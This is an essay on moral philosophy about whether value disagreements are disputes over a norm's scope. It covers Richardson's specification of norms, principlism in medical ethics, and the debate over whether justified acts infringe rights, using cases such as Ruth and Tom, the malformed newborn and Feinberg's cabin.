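# When value disagreements are really disputes about scope of application

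## What makes a disagreement one about scope

People usually argue about values in general terms, saying that honesty matters more than kindness or that nobody should lie. A statement of what people should or should not do, such as "do not lie", is a norm, and every norm has a scope, which is the set of situations, people and actions its holder means it to apply to. Speakers rarely state the scope, so two people can seem to disagree when they have different situations in mind, or can share a norm and argue over whom it covers. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1930s over how much moral disagreement is really about scope. The question now also matters for the documents in which AI developers set out how their models should behave, because one document has to serve people who disagree.

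Suppose Ruth says that honesty matters more than kindness, and Tom says the reverse. Ruth is thinking of a doctor who has a patient's biopsy result, while Tom is thinking of a friend who asks whether he likes the scarf she knitted for him. Yet they agree that the doctor should tell the truth and that Tom should call the scarf lovely.

Most people seem to be in this position. *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy* (Jensen, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier study by the psychologist Emma Levine, which varied whether the truth would hurt immediately and whether the hearer could use it. When the truth hurt and had no use, as with the scarf, 66.7% of participants thought lying was more moral. When it hurt but was useful, as with the biopsy, 89.1% preferred the truth. If both figures hold for the same population, at least 56% of it sides with Tom about gifts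 and with Ruth about diagnoses. A third of participants did not endorse lying even in the first case, so stating the scope would not reconcile everyone.

### Five sources of disagreement

A quarrel like Ruth and Tom's can have five sources, and real quarrels often have more than one.

| Source | Ruth and Tom's version | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched scopes | She means diagnoses and he means gifts | Saying which situations each has in mind |
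| Boundary dispute | Both think doctors owe patients the truth, but they differ on whether this covers a patient who has not asked | Argument about why doctors owe it |
| Facts | They differ on whether bad news slows recovery | Evidence |
| Meaning of a word | They differ on whether keeping silent counts as "lying" | Separating the senses |
| Priority of values | They agree that truth and comfort both matter here, and each puts a different one first | Possibly nothing |

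A disagreement that comes from mismatched scopes disappears once the parties state the scope they have in mind. In *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, Ragsdale retells a well-known example that the psychologist Karl Duncker gave in 1939. Taking interest on a loan was a sin in biblical times and is routine today. But borrowers then were generally in desperate need, whereas under capitalism they borrow to make a profit, and it seems fair for the lender to get a share. The old condemnation and the modern acceptance concern different practices with the same name. Ragsdale noticed something similar in a standard questionnaire that has people rank values by importance. When asked to explain their rankings, the people who put "equality" first meant something different by it from those who put it last.

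Duncker went further and proposed that, in general, groups that value a practice differently also understand it differently. Ragsdale applies the idea to abortion, since opponents generally regard the fetus as fully human and supporters generally do not. But abortion is a poor fit with moneylending. An ancient critic of usury may well drop the objection once a business loan is described. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate already know they are talking about the same operation in the same week of pregnancy, so telling them this changes nothing. They share a norm against killing human beings and disagree about who counts as one. This boundary dispute can be as serious as any moral disagreement, because the answer decides who gets protection.

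Disputes about facts are more familiar. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), people often disagree about the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects.

Disputes about words are harder to spot because they can look just like boundary disputes. Two people arguing over whether an act is "really torture" may agree on everything the interrogator is allowed to do and differ only about how to use the word, or they may disagree about what the interrogator is allowed to do. Even a dispute purely about usage can matter. Chalmers points out in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) that whether a community counts an act as torture can make a grave difference to its attitude to the act, and that people's lives can depend on what the law includes under "murder". Plunkett and Sundell similarly argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of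 Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) that two people who dispute a word's meaning may really disagree about which concept they ought to use.

When two people agree on the facts of a fully described case but still judge it differently, they have a residual conflict, which may be a boundary dispute or a clash of priorities. Philosophers have a stricter category, "radical" disagreement, which would persist even under the best conditions for inquiry that humans could hope for, and they dispute how much of it exists. Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people in the 1950s and found that their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways he thought differences in factual belief could not explain. John Doris and colleagues make a similar, tentative case about the "culture of honor" in the American South, which permits harsh retaliation for small insults. Critics reply that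 people might have converged if they had reflected more systematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats confident estimates of how common radical disagreement is as premature, since philosophers have not settled which influences on moral judgement count as distortions.

### Conflict in one person, disagreement between two

Disagreements are between people, but one person can face a conflict by holding two norms and being unable to follow both. Tom, at his mother's hospital bed, may feel bound both to tell her the truth and to spare her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives a standard example from Plato, in which the owner of a borrowed weapon wants it back when he is no longer safe to have it. Most people feel the conflict but easily reach the same verdict, because preventing harm plainly matters more than returning property. Two people can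 also disagree without either feeling a conflict, if one cares only about truth and the other only about comfort.

Queloz (2023), in *The Dworkin–Williams debate*, cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that value conflict is more often something a person with a generous range of values "could find enacted in himself" than a clash between single-minded egalitarians and single-minded libertarians. He is probably right, and if so, a disagreement between two people with such a range is likely to be about where one value gives way to another. Ruth and Tom, for example, both value honesty and kindness. They can still disagree about when one gives way to the other, and they can look for that point case by case.

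The two problems still need separate solutions. Ruth might resolve her conflict by deciding that honesty gives way only in trivial matters, and Tom might resolve his by deciding that it gives way whenever the listener is frightened. Each would then have consistent norms, but they would disagree more sharply than before. The philosopher Henry Richardson uses the term "specification" for narrowing a norm by adding clauses on when and to whom it applies, and two people may add different clauses.

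Even people who agree about everything can come into conflict. In *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, McConnell (1988) imagines two parents, Sally and Frank, who have each promised a daughter the same doll for a birthday the next day, but the only shop in town has one left. Neither parent has conflicting obligations, and each can accept that the other ought to buy the doll, but they cannot both succeed. McConnell says a moral theory has "internal harmony" if it never requires incompatible acts of one person, and "social harmony" if it never requires incompatible acts of different people. He shows that a theory can have the first without the second. Under egoism, for example, everyone should pursue their own interest, so two rivals may each be clearly required to acquire the same piece of land.

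### A test in four steps

Step 1 is to describe one case fully, because details that look minor can change many people's judgments. In one of Levine's experiments, summarised by Chicago Booth, her business school, a manager has a list of employees to lay off within the month, and one of them drops in on a Friday afternoon to ask about the reorganisation. Just under 23% of participants thought it acceptable for the manager to lie. When the story added that the employee was getting married the next day, 52% did.

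Ruth's example needs the same care, because "a doctor's diagnosis" covers several cases. Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, surveyed 737 patients, relatives, physicians and members of the public in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. About 90% wanted the patient to learn that she had cancer, but only 25% of the public and 7% of the physicians wanted her to learn of a poor prognosis. Two people who both speak of "telling the patient" could easily disagree about whether that includes a poor prognosis without noticing.

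Step 2 is to collect verdicts. Ruth and Tom each answer questions like "What should this doctor do this afternoon?" before hearing the other's answer. The questions leave out the words "honesty" and "kindness". If Ruth and Tom agree about both the biopsy and the scarf, their general statements never conflicted.

Ruth and Tom might still disagree about a rule, though. Jensen and colleagues found that people who approve of some lies still think better of a speaker who tells the truth without first checking how it will affect the listener. They suggest this is because people care more about preventing harmful lies than about allowing kind ones. In an earlier experiment with small sums of money, participants rated the morality of four acts on a seven-point scale. Harmful lies were the only act rated below the midpoint, at 3.16, while harmful truths scored 4.31 and helpful lies 4.80. So Ruth and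 Tom could agree on every case and still differ over what to tell a newly qualified doctor, who will sometimes misjudge which case she is facing.

Step 3 is to settle the facts, or to stipulate them if nobody can settle them. For example, we can ask Tom whether the doctor should tell the patient the news if it won't slow his recovery. If Tom now says yes, he and Ruth disagreed about whether the news would slow recovery.

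Step 4 is to restate any remaining dispute without the contested word, which Chalmers calls the method of elimination. The parties look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute is substantive and they can argue about that sentence directly. Otherwise, the original dispute was probably about the word. If the new sentence might hide another verbal dispute, they stop using its key word too and repeat the step.

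One of his examples concerns Sue, who said something false that she believed was true. One person says that Sue lied and another says that she did not, but they agree on everything else, including how far to blame her. If they stopped using the word "lie", they would have nothing left to argue about. People arguing over whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer could stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about a lot, including whether he used the knife.

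The method also reveals when agreement is only apparent. Queloz recounts that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to end the conflict between liberty and equality by defining liberty as the part of a person's freedom that a government would do wrong to restrict. Under this definition, a law that rightly restricts some people for the sake of equality takes away none of their liberty. Williams objected that the people on the losing side still need a way to express what they have lost, and that the winners should be able to acknowledge it. The dispute remains even without the word "liberty". The law has stopped some people from doing what they want, and the two philosophers disagree about whether those people have a loss that their fellow citizens should recognise.

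If Ruth and Tom also bar "right", "ought" and "should", they may be unable to state any disagreement, but that wouldn't show that they agree. Chalmers suggests that such words may be "bedrock", so basic that no simpler vocabulary can express what is at issue. In practice, then, they would bar "honest", "lie" and "kind" but keep "should".

### Ten cases for Ruth and Tom

The tally below is invented, though several of the situations resemble ones that Levine's participants considered.

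| Case | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A friend asks if you like the scarf she knitted | Lie | Lie |
| 2. A colleague asks about his ugly suit a minute before his speech | Lie | Lie |
| 3. He asks the evening before, with another suit in the wardrobe | Truth | Truth |
| 4. A patient asks for her biopsy result, and the cancer is treatable | Truth | Truth |
| 5. A child asks whether the dog suffered when the car hit it | Lie | Lie |
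| 6. A student asks if an essay is good enough, a week before the deadline | Truth | Truth |
| 7. A woman with dementia asks when her dead husband will be home | Lie | Lie |
| 8. A buyer asks whether the car has been in a crash | Truth | Truth |
| 9. A heart patient asks for his biopsy result the night before surgery | Truth | Lie |
| 10. A patient has not asked, and her family begs the doctor not to tell her that she has cancer | Tell her | Do not tell her |

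Ruth and Tom agree on eight of the ten cases. On the ninth, Tom fears that the shock will make the operation more dangerous, but he changes his verdict when a cardiologist assures them both that it won't. Nothing resolves their disagreement on the tenth. Without using the words "honest" or "kind", Ruth says that the doctor should tell the woman regardless of what the family wants, and Tom says that the doctor should respect the family's wish unless the woman asks.

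The kind of conflict that remains depends on Tom's reasons. If he thinks doctors owe the truth only to patients who ask for it, he and Ruth have a boundary dispute. If he thinks the doctor does owe it to this woman, but that her family's care for her matters more, they differ on priority. Either way, this is a new disagreement, which they discovered only through the test. Their original quarrel, over biopsies and scarves, was entirely a matter of mismatched scopes.

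Real people disagree about the tenth case too. In the Jeddah survey, 51.5% of the group labelled as patients rejected withholding information at a relative's request, and 43.1% accepted it. The head count implies that this group includes relatives, who may see the matter differently. Among health professionals, 73.1% rejected withholding the information.

Ruth and Tom's agreement on eight cases out of ten depends as much on who wrote the list as on Ruth and Tom themselves. Suppose a hospital committee keeps the scarf and the treatable cancer but replaces the other eight cases with variants of the family's request, in which the patient is 40 or 90, the prognosis is good or poor, and the plea comes from a husband or a son. Ruth and Tom might then agree on two cases out of ten, though their values haven't changed. If all ten cases were about presents, they would agree on every one.

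Weighting the cases does not solve this problem. If they are weighted by frequency, questions about scarves and suits would far outweigh the rest, since they come up all the time and most people face the family's request once or twice in a lifetime. If they are weighted by what is at stake, the family's request might count for more than the other nine together. Nobody has a complete list of moral situations from which to draw a fair sample, which is a problem for survey researchers as well. A single case like the tenth is enough to show that two people have a residual conflict somewhere, but they could agree on any number of cases and still have one.

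## How specifying a norm can remove a conflict

The doctor in Ruth and Tom's tenth case may hold both of their norms herself. She thinks that doctors should tell patients the truth and that they should respect the wishes of families, but in this case she cannot do both. Henry Richardson's 1990 paper, *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*, proposes that someone in her position rewrite one or both norms in more detail until they no longer conflict, giving a reason for each detail added. For instance, she might conclude that respecting a family means letting them help decide how the patient hears the news, but not whether, because the patient is entitled to the news. She would still hold both norms and could now follow both.

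### Why deducing and weighing fall short

Richardson offered specification as an alternative to two older methods. One is deduction, which takes a norm as a premise, adds the facts and draws a conclusion. This works badly when norms conflict. If the doctor's norms have no exceptions, she can deduce both that she must tell the patient and that she must not. If they do have exceptions, she can deduce nothing about this patient, whose case may be one of them. Many philosophers also think deduction misdescribes how people reason about morality, as Furlan (2024) notes in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*.

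The other method is balancing, which means judging which consideration weighs more in a particular case. It goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, and that any of them can give way to a weightier one. *Compassionate Principlism* retells an example from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A physician has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She considers whether the library can wait and whether a colleague could take over. If the patient will probably die without her, the patient's life weighs more than the promise.

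Few people would disagree with that verdict. Richardson, whom Furlan quotes, complains that intuitive balancing is arbitrary and lacks rational grounding. This complaint matters most in hard cases. If Ruth says that truth weighs more in the tenth case and Tom says that the family's wish does, neither has given a reason that the other can examine.

### What counts as a specification

Richardson's method works only on norms that hold generally, meaning for most acts of a kind and not for all of them. To compare two such norms, he takes the "absolute counterpart" of each, which is the same norm with "generally" removed, so that it has no exceptions. One norm then specifies another if it meets four conditions:

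1. Both norms are of the same type, for example both requirements or both permissions.
2. Whatever satisfies the absolute counterpart of the new norm also satisfies the absolute counterpart of the original.
3. The new norm adds substantive clauses about who acts, toward whom, when, where, how or why. Rearranging the logic, or simply declaring an exception, is not enough.
4. The added clauses are relevant to the original norm.

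A specification of the norm that doctors should generally respect patients' autonomy might require them to do so by following the instructions that patients wrote while still competent. Any doctor who follows these instructions is also respecting autonomy, so the second condition holds.

For prohibitions, we need to apply the second condition by comparing the acts that each rule forbids. Suppose "do not lie to patients" becomes "do not lie to patients about their diagnosis". The condition holds because the original rule already forbade every lie that the new one forbids. It can seem to fail because a doctor who lies about the waiting time breaks the original rule without breaking the new one. *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, which applies Richardson's method to public health, requires, roughly, that the new norm, made absolute, be an instance of the old one, made absolute.

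The same example shows why the original norm must hold only generally. If the doctor believes that nobody may ever lie to a patient, she can still write down the narrower rule about diagnoses. But her exceptionless rule still forbids the lie about the waiting time, so she would have to abandon that rule to escape the conflict. If she believes only that lying to patients is generally wrong, she already accepts that there may be exceptions, and the narrower norm helps her identify them. The new norm also holds only generally, so she can revise it later.

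Furlan objects that Richardson makes two incompatible demands of a specified norm. It must preserve the original norm, but it must also change what the doctor is committed to, or it could not remove a conflict. The word "generally" removes much of the difficulty, because the original norm never settled the cases that the clause leaves out. But the logical condition does little to protect the original norm, since even "Do not lie to patients on Tuesdays" satisfies it. Only the relevance condition rules that out, and deciding what is relevant takes moral judgement.

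### The newborn child

Richardson's own example is a severely malformed newborn whose parents sincerely want the doctors to let the child die by withholding food and fluids. Van der Wilt, Grutters and colleagues (2018), in *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation in decisions on participation*, give a shortened version. It starts from three norms:

- Generally, it is wrong to kill innocent persons.
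- Generally, we should respect parents' reasonable choices about their children.
- Generally, we should act in the best interests of people in our care.

The norm on parents' choices favours letting the child die, but the norm against killing seems to forbid it. The deliberators ask what the norm against killing is for. They may come to see it as one way of respecting persons, and then ask what makes persons worthy of respect. One possible answer is self-consciousness.

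If the deliberators accept that answer, they can add a clause about whom the norm protects. Under the narrower norm, it is generally wrong to kill innocent people who have attained self-consciousness or could develop it. If the evidence shows that this child is extremely unlikely ever to become self-conscious, the norm does not apply, and the doctors may do as the parents ask.

Suppose instead that the child has some prospect of self-conscious life. The norm against killing then applies, and the deliberators can narrow the other norm so that it requires them to respect parents' reasonable choices only if those choices respect the child's rights. The doctors would therefore overrule the parents.

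In both versions, the clause comes from an account of what the norm is for, unlike an exception made for convenience, such as "killing innocent persons is wrong unless their parents ask for it". But the result is only as convincing as the account. Anyone who thinks every living human being deserves the same protection will reject the clause about self-consciousness, and the conflict will return. Van der Wilt and colleagues also regard letting the child die as consistent with all the norms, including the one about best interests. That is true only if living longer would not benefit the child.

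Richardson tests a clause by how well it coheres with the deliberators' other moral commitments and with what they propose to do. If they found that their clause about self-consciousness permitted some other killing that they were sure was wrong, they would have reason to revise it. Coherence requires more than consistency. *The principle of respect for autonomy* cites the Danish philosopher Klemens Kappel, who also wants beliefs to explain one another, and the general beliefs that do the explaining to be few and simple.

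### Use in medical ethics

Beauchamp and Childress wrote the most influential textbook in bioethics, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. It has four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and justice. In the first few editions, they resolved conflicts between these principles by balancing. The philosopher David DeGrazia then developed Richardson's method for medical ethics, and Beauchamp and Childress adopted it in later editions, an approach known as specified principlism. They use specification to develop policies and balancing to decide particular cases, including conflicts that no policy has prevented.

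Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that would help her. Autonomy favours accepting her refusal and beneficence favours treating her. A hospital could specify autonomy as "respect the refusals of competent patients" and beneficence as "provide beneficial treatment to patients who have not competently refused it". The two norms no longer conflict, and the hospital still has to find out whether she is competent.

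*Outline of the Dual Value Theory*, a later work by DeGrazia and Joseph Millum, also relies on coherence. They assume that no level of moral thinking, whether principles, rules or judgements about specific cases, deserves priority. A firm judgement about one patient can therefore lead a hospital to rewrite its policy, and the policy can also lead it to revise such a judgement.

Van der Wilt and colleagues tried the method on a real controversy, which was whether the main trials of four new anticlotting drugs should have included premenopausal women. Doctors use these drugs to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The trials enrolled patients in their early seventies, 60 to 65% of them men, and left out premenopausal women. Doctors prescribe the drugs to these women anyway, and evidence has since emerged that the drugs cause them more abnormal bleeding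 than the older treatment does.

In the paper, two norms favour leaving the women out. Participants should generally get more benefit than harm from a trial, and useful treatments should generally reach patients as fast as possible. A more varied group of participants would have delayed the treatment. A third norm, that doctors should generally not offer treatments without good evidence that they are safe and effective, favours including the women.

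The authors narrow the norm about speed to patients who have no effective treatment. That seems right, because speed matters most to them, and these women had the older drugs. The authors then narrow the norm about benefit and harm to participants "who are not altruistically motivated", since it may be paternalistic to stop a woman from accepting a risk to help future patients. They conclude that the trials should have included premenopausal women.

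The clause about altruism is harder to accept. As written, it removes the limit on harm for anyone who volunteers to help others, however dangerous the trial. Most research ethics committees would presumably want a further clause capping the risk.

### More than one coherent answer

Critics doubt that coherence can pick out a single specification. The table gives three ways to remove the conflict over the newborn. The clauses about self-consciousness and children's rights are Richardson's, although he suggests the one about children's rights for a child who might become self-conscious. The clause about positive acts is added for comparison.

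| Clause | What happens to the child | Effect on other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Killing is generally wrong if the victim is or could become self-conscious | The doctors may let the child die | The norm does not protect anyone who never had self-consciousness and never will |
| Killing is generally wrong if it involves a positive act, such as an injection | The doctors may let the child die | The norm does not forbid starving a healthy baby |
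| Parents' choices generally deserve respect if they respect the child's rights | The doctors feed the child, if the child has a right to food | Someone must decide which rights a newborn has |

Coherence helps somewhat here. The clause about positive acts looks bad once we consider the healthy baby, unless another norm protects that baby. But people who disagree about what gives a life its value could each defend one of the other two clauses and still have consistent beliefs.

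Carson Strong, a bioethicist who favours casuistry (reasoning by comparison with clearer cases), argues that specification depends on casuistry to decide which of two conflicting principles has priority. Robert Veatch similarly thinks that people who specify principles are in effect ranking them within a limited domain. The newborn case shows why this is a problem. Deliberators who narrow the norm against killing but leave the norm on parents' choices unchanged have given the parents' choice priority. If they did so simply because the parents' wish seemed more important, they have balanced the two norms and added the result to one of them as a clause.

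*Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that specifying and balancing both require a theory of what is good and bad for human beings, which the four principles do not include. People can also disagree about how widely to look for coherence. *The independence of medical ethics* distinguishes looking for coherence only among the norms of medicine from treating those norms as applications of principles that cover all of morality. A rule that is consistent with everything else doctors do may fit badly with what they believe as parents or citizens.

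Richardson can reply that he never promised a unique answer. He claims that specification can often resolve a conflict, and he leaves every clause open to revision. A clause gives opponents something to test. When Ruth says that truth weighs more, Tom can only agree or disagree. When she says that patients need the truth so that they can plan the time they have left, Tom can ask about a patient who has an hour to live. This is an advantage over balancing. Such testing can eliminate bad clauses, but it may leave several good ones. Furlan says that supporters of specification have not yet shown how to choose among rival versions, and the newborn case gives no reason to think he is wrong.

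The method may also be closer to deduction than Richardson suggested. Paulo (2016) argues in *Specifying Specification* that the method, once spelled out, looks "astonishingly similar" to deduction as legal theorists understand it. Once the deliberators have their clause about self-consciousness and a firm prognosis, the verdict on the newborn follows almost automatically. Richardson expected that adequately specified norms would make it "sufficiently obvious what ought to be done". Almost all the moral difficulty is therefore in choosing the clause, which deduction does not help with.

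### Whether anyone could write all the clauses

A different objection is that morality is too complicated for any set of rules. The philosopher John McDowell argued that however carefully we wrote a moral code, cases would turn up in which following it mechanically struck us as wrong. For example, it can be kind to tell a friend that you like her scarf, and also kind to tell a colleague that his suit is ugly while he still has time to change. On McDowell's view, there may be no way to describe what all kind acts have in common without using a moral word like "kind".

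Furlan defends this claim, the "uncodifiability thesis", and uses it against specification. He argues that there may be infinitely many combinations of facts that could affect a moral judgement, so no finite principle could take account of them all. But a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as "divisible by two" sorts infinitely many numbers without error. To defeat specification, Furlan also needs McDowell's claim that moral cases have no pattern that a rule could state.

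Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that there must be a pattern. People learn a word like "kind" from limited examples and then apply it to new cases, which they could not do if kind acts had nothing in common. Furlan answers that a pattern may exist even though no rule can capture it. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the thesis shows only that people are limited in the rules they can formulate. For a hospital, it hardly matters whether a complete rule is impossible or just beyond anyone's ability to write.

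Furlan's practical worries are more persuasive. He compares a fully specified morality to the US tax code, which he puts at 70,000 pages. Whenever two specified norms conflicted, somebody would have to add another, and people would also need guidance on applying the existing ones. He cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that rules always need interpretation because language is open-ended. The clause about the newborn needs interpretation too, since doctors could disagree about what counts as self-consciousness.

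Defenders of principles mostly accept the uncodifiability thesis but deny that it does much harm. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, argues that resolving conflicts of principle requires judgement, in both ethics and law, and that one purpose of principles is to limit that judgement while leaving some discretion. He and Childress say that no general moral theory has ever produced a fully specified system for health care. Furlan thinks that anyone who starts adding clauses will struggle to know where to stop. But the obvious place for doctors to stop is where their norms settle the cases they face. The newborn's doctors need to know whether the norm against killing covers this child, and can settle the rules on organ donation later. The uncodifiability thesis is a strong objection to a complete rulebook, but Richardson's method does not require one.

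### When two people specify the same norm

A doctor specifying her own norms has to satisfy only herself, but Ruth and Tom have to satisfy each other. Suppose Ruth adds "whether or not they ask" to the norm "tell patients their diagnosis", because people need the news to plan their lives. Tom adds "when they ask", because some people would rather leave bad news to their families. Both versions meet Richardson's conditions, and each may fit perfectly with the other beliefs of the person who holds it, so the method doesn't resolve their disagreement about the tenth case.

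Such differences are likely under Beauchamp and Childress's theory. *Toward a Global Bioethics* explains that they believe everyone committed to morality shares certain universal norms, but that "particular moralities" supply much of the detail. These include religious traditions, such as Talmudic law, and professional guidelines. People can therefore sincerely share a norm and still have inherited different versions of it.

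*Pandemics and the precautionary principle* suggests that when people in a democracy propose conflicting specifications, they can imagine more options, assess the arguments and look for consensus through dialogue. If all that fails, they can vote. A vote would decide what a hospital does about the woman in the tenth case, but it would not show that Tom had misunderstood the duty to tell the truth.

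In his 2018 book *Articulating the Moral Community*, Richardson claims that a moral norm is sometimes indeterminate, so that there is not yet a correct answer about what it requires, and that the moral community can then create one. Cruft (2023), in *Moral powers and the moral community*, describes three stages. First, someone who has a right and someone who owes them the matching duty work out together what the duty involves. Others then notice their solution and copy it until it is widespread. Finally, the community ratifies the solution by broadly recognising it as a reasonable response to a moral problem.

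Suppose a doctor asks each patient at the first appointment whether she wants to hear her results herself or have a relative hear them. Patients like the arrangement, other doctors adopt it, and eventually almost everyone regards it as reasonable. On Richardson's account, asking this question could then become part of what doctors owe their patients. One of his own examples is a norm that forbids medical trials in which some participants get a placebo, unless the trial tests whether a fairly cheap treatment would be better for the host community than no treatment.

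Cruft finds much of this convincing, including the idea that a huge, unorganised community can act together. He is less sure that it can change its mind. Richardson mostly writes as if the community can only fill gaps, but he also says that future generations could undo a new norm. Cruft prefers the view that it only fills gaps, though he worries that one generation could then bind all later ones.

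His main concern is whether the community is exercising a power. If you trip and hurt yourself in front of me, I have to help you, but you have not used any moral power over me. Your injury has triggered a duty I already had. A promise is different, because the person who makes it intends to create a duty by making it. Richardson says that people at the first stage must not believe that morality leaves their question open, since that belief would make it hard to take the question seriously. But then they cannot intend to create a new duty, so what they do looks more like tripping than promising.

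Cruft's solution is to let people know that they may be creating a duty. He argues that they can suspect this and still consider carefully everything that matters. This would also help Ruth and Tom, who could recognise that their question is still open and look for a rule that both could accept. Otherwise they must both believe that it already has an answer, and each has to think the other is mistaken.

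The final stage does not require everyone to think the new rule is best. Tom could recognise Ruth's rule as a reasonable response and still prefer his own. But the community must first converge on a rule, and here it may be far from doing so. The patients' group in the Jeddah survey, for example, was closely split over withholding information at a relative's request. If the norm is indeterminate here, a community that divided has not yet made either Ruth's version or Tom's the correct one.

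## Arguments that specification moves a conflict without ending it

The doctor in the tenth case can define her duty to the family more narrowly so that she can follow all her norms, but the family still does not get what it begged for. Critics of specification think this result is typical. In their view, rewording a norm removes the contradiction but not what made the case hard. Philosophers have developed this objection most fully for rights, using a story about a cabin.

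*Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (Feinberg, 1977) describes a hiker caught in the mountains by an unexpected blizzard. She finds an empty cabin, locked and boarded up for the winter, and smashes a window to get in. For three days she eats the owner's food and burns his wooden furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone agrees that she may do this, but philosophers disagree about what has happened to the owner's right to his cabin.

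### Two accounts of the owner's right

Feinberg thinks the hiker acts rightly but still infringes the owner's right. He relies on a distinction from Thomson's *Self-Defense and Rights* (1976). You infringe someone's right if you do something they have a right against your doing. You violate the right only if you also act wrongly. On this infringement view, the owner's right still covers the days of the storm, but the hiker may act against it.

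Specificationists about rights think that a right's exceptions are part of its content. The owner has a right that people stay out of his cabin except in emergencies, so the hiker doesn't violate that right by entering in an emergency. Russ Shafer-Landau, Christopher Wellman and John Oberdiek have defended this view.

Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, presents the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

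1. The owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin.
2. Therefore everyone else has a duty not to use it without his permission.
3. Therefore nobody else may use it without his permission.
4. The hiker may use it without his permission.

Hardly anyone wants to give up the fourth claim and leave the hiker to die of cold outside the door. Shafer-Landau gives up the first, replacing the exclusive right with a narrower one that has an exception for emergencies. He complains that infringement theorists have never said which step they reject. That seems unfair to Feinberg, who accepts that people may sometimes justifiably fail to do their duty and so rejects the step from the second claim to the third. Shafer-Landau thinks this makes no sense, because having a full duty not to do something means being forbidden to do it, so by this point they are partly arguing about the word "duty".

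Infringement theorists also find it odd that the owner's rights should depend on whether a stranger gets caught in the snow, since the owner has done nothing to lose any of them. But on the specificationist view he hasn't lost any, because his right had this exception all along. Shafer-Landau compares two people who each have a right not to be killed unless they credibly threaten to kill someone. If one of them draws a loaded pistol and takes aim, they still have identical rights, but only the other is protected from being killed. The owner's right is likewise unchanged but doesn't protect him in this case, though the reason is bad luck and not a threat he made.

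### What the hiker owes

The main argument for the infringement view is based on what the hiker owes the owner after the storm. Feinberg says she should feel grateful to him and sorry about the damage, and above all she owes him compensation for the food, the window and the furniture. If the owner had no right against her, he could hope for her sympathy or charity, but she could hardly have a duty to pay him.

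Thomson makes the same argument with a different example. A child will die without protein, and the only supply within reach is the steak in a rich neighbour's locked freezer. The neighbour is away and can't be contacted. You may break in and take a steak, but you have to pay for it and for the damage. She thinks this duty to pay shows conclusively that you infringed one of his rights.

Philosophers use the term "moral residue" for what remains after a justified act, such as a debt, an apology owed or a reason for regret. If residue is a sign that the norms really conflicted, then rewriting the norms until they fit together hides the conflict.

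Shafer-Landau replies that people often owe money without having infringed a right. A driver who fills her tank has to pay the owner of the petrol station, but she infringes his rights only if she leaves without paying. The cabin owner might similarly have a right that nobody use his cabin without paying for what they use. The hiker would then respect his right by paying.

This shows that a debt does not prove an infringement. But the driver accepts the price at which the petrol station's owner offers petrol, while the cabin owner made no offer, so we need some other reason to include a clause about payment in the cabin owner's right. The obvious reason is that the hiker has used up the owner's things, which is the same fact Feinberg started from.

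Shafer-Landau's better reply is that the owner's interests do not disappear when they are too weak to justify keeping the hiker out. We counted them when we worked out what his right covers, and they can still explain why the hiker should regret the damage. This is convincing, but it concedes a lot to the critics of specification. The rights no longer conflict because the conflict is now between the interests underneath them, and the residue comes from that conflict.

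Compensation is also poor evidence for the infringement view, because it isn't always owed when a right is infringed. If I run across your lawn to save a child from drowning next door, infringement theorists should say that I infringe your right, yet I owe you nothing. They can answer that I owe nothing because I did no damage. But then whether I owe compensation depends on something besides the infringement, and Shafer-Landau points out that specificationists can appeal to the same thing.

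Killings make the pattern harder to explain. Thomson thinks that if you are about to kill me through no fault of your own, and I kill you to save my life, I owe compensation. But she does not think the driver of a runaway trolley who turns it away from five workers and kills one on another track owes the dead worker's heirs anything. Both victims were innocent. The difference may be that I gained from the death and the driver did not. The hiker also gained at the owner's expense, and we can see why she should pay for that without first deciding exactly what his right covered.

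The law is inconsistent too. Schauer observes in *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* that the American state typically compensates people when it takes their property to build a highway or a hospital. But it typically pays them nothing when it restricts their speech because of a clear and present danger. If every justified infringement created a debt, the state would owe the speakers too. Perhaps it does, or perhaps we compensate people for property mainly because property has a price.

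So residue does not settle which account of rights is correct, but it does count against the view that a well-specified norm leaves nothing to regret. After telling the woman in the tenth case that she has cancer, the doctor should probably still sit down with the family and explain why she went against their wishes. Their distress matters even though the doctor's narrower norm determines what she should do about the diagnosis.

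### Whether the weighing comes first

A more damaging objection is that people must decide the cases before they can write the exceptions. In Thomson's main example, an aggressor is driving a tank at a victim who has an anti-tank gun and nowhere to hide. Most people think the victim may fire, but this needs explaining if everyone has a right not to be killed.

One answer is that people only have a right not to be killed wrongly. The victim may then kill the aggressor because doing so isn't wrong, but that is what we wanted to explain. "One does not mind all circles, but this circle is too small", she writes. A rule that doctors must tell patients the truth unless the family's wishes matter more has the same problem. Ruth and Tom could both accept it and still disagree about when the family's wishes matter more.

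Another answer states the exception in factual terms: people have a right not to be killed unless they are trying to kill someone who has every reason to believe that he can survive only by killing them. This isn't obviously circular, but it doesn't cover enough cases. An attacker driving a tank might be hallucinating that he is defending his family, or he might have strapped a baby to the front of the tank. Thomson thinks the victim may still fire in both cases, and that a trolley driver may turn the trolley. Each verdict requires a new exception. If we can find the exceptions only by first deciding when killing is permissible, the resulting right cannot explain why it is permissible.

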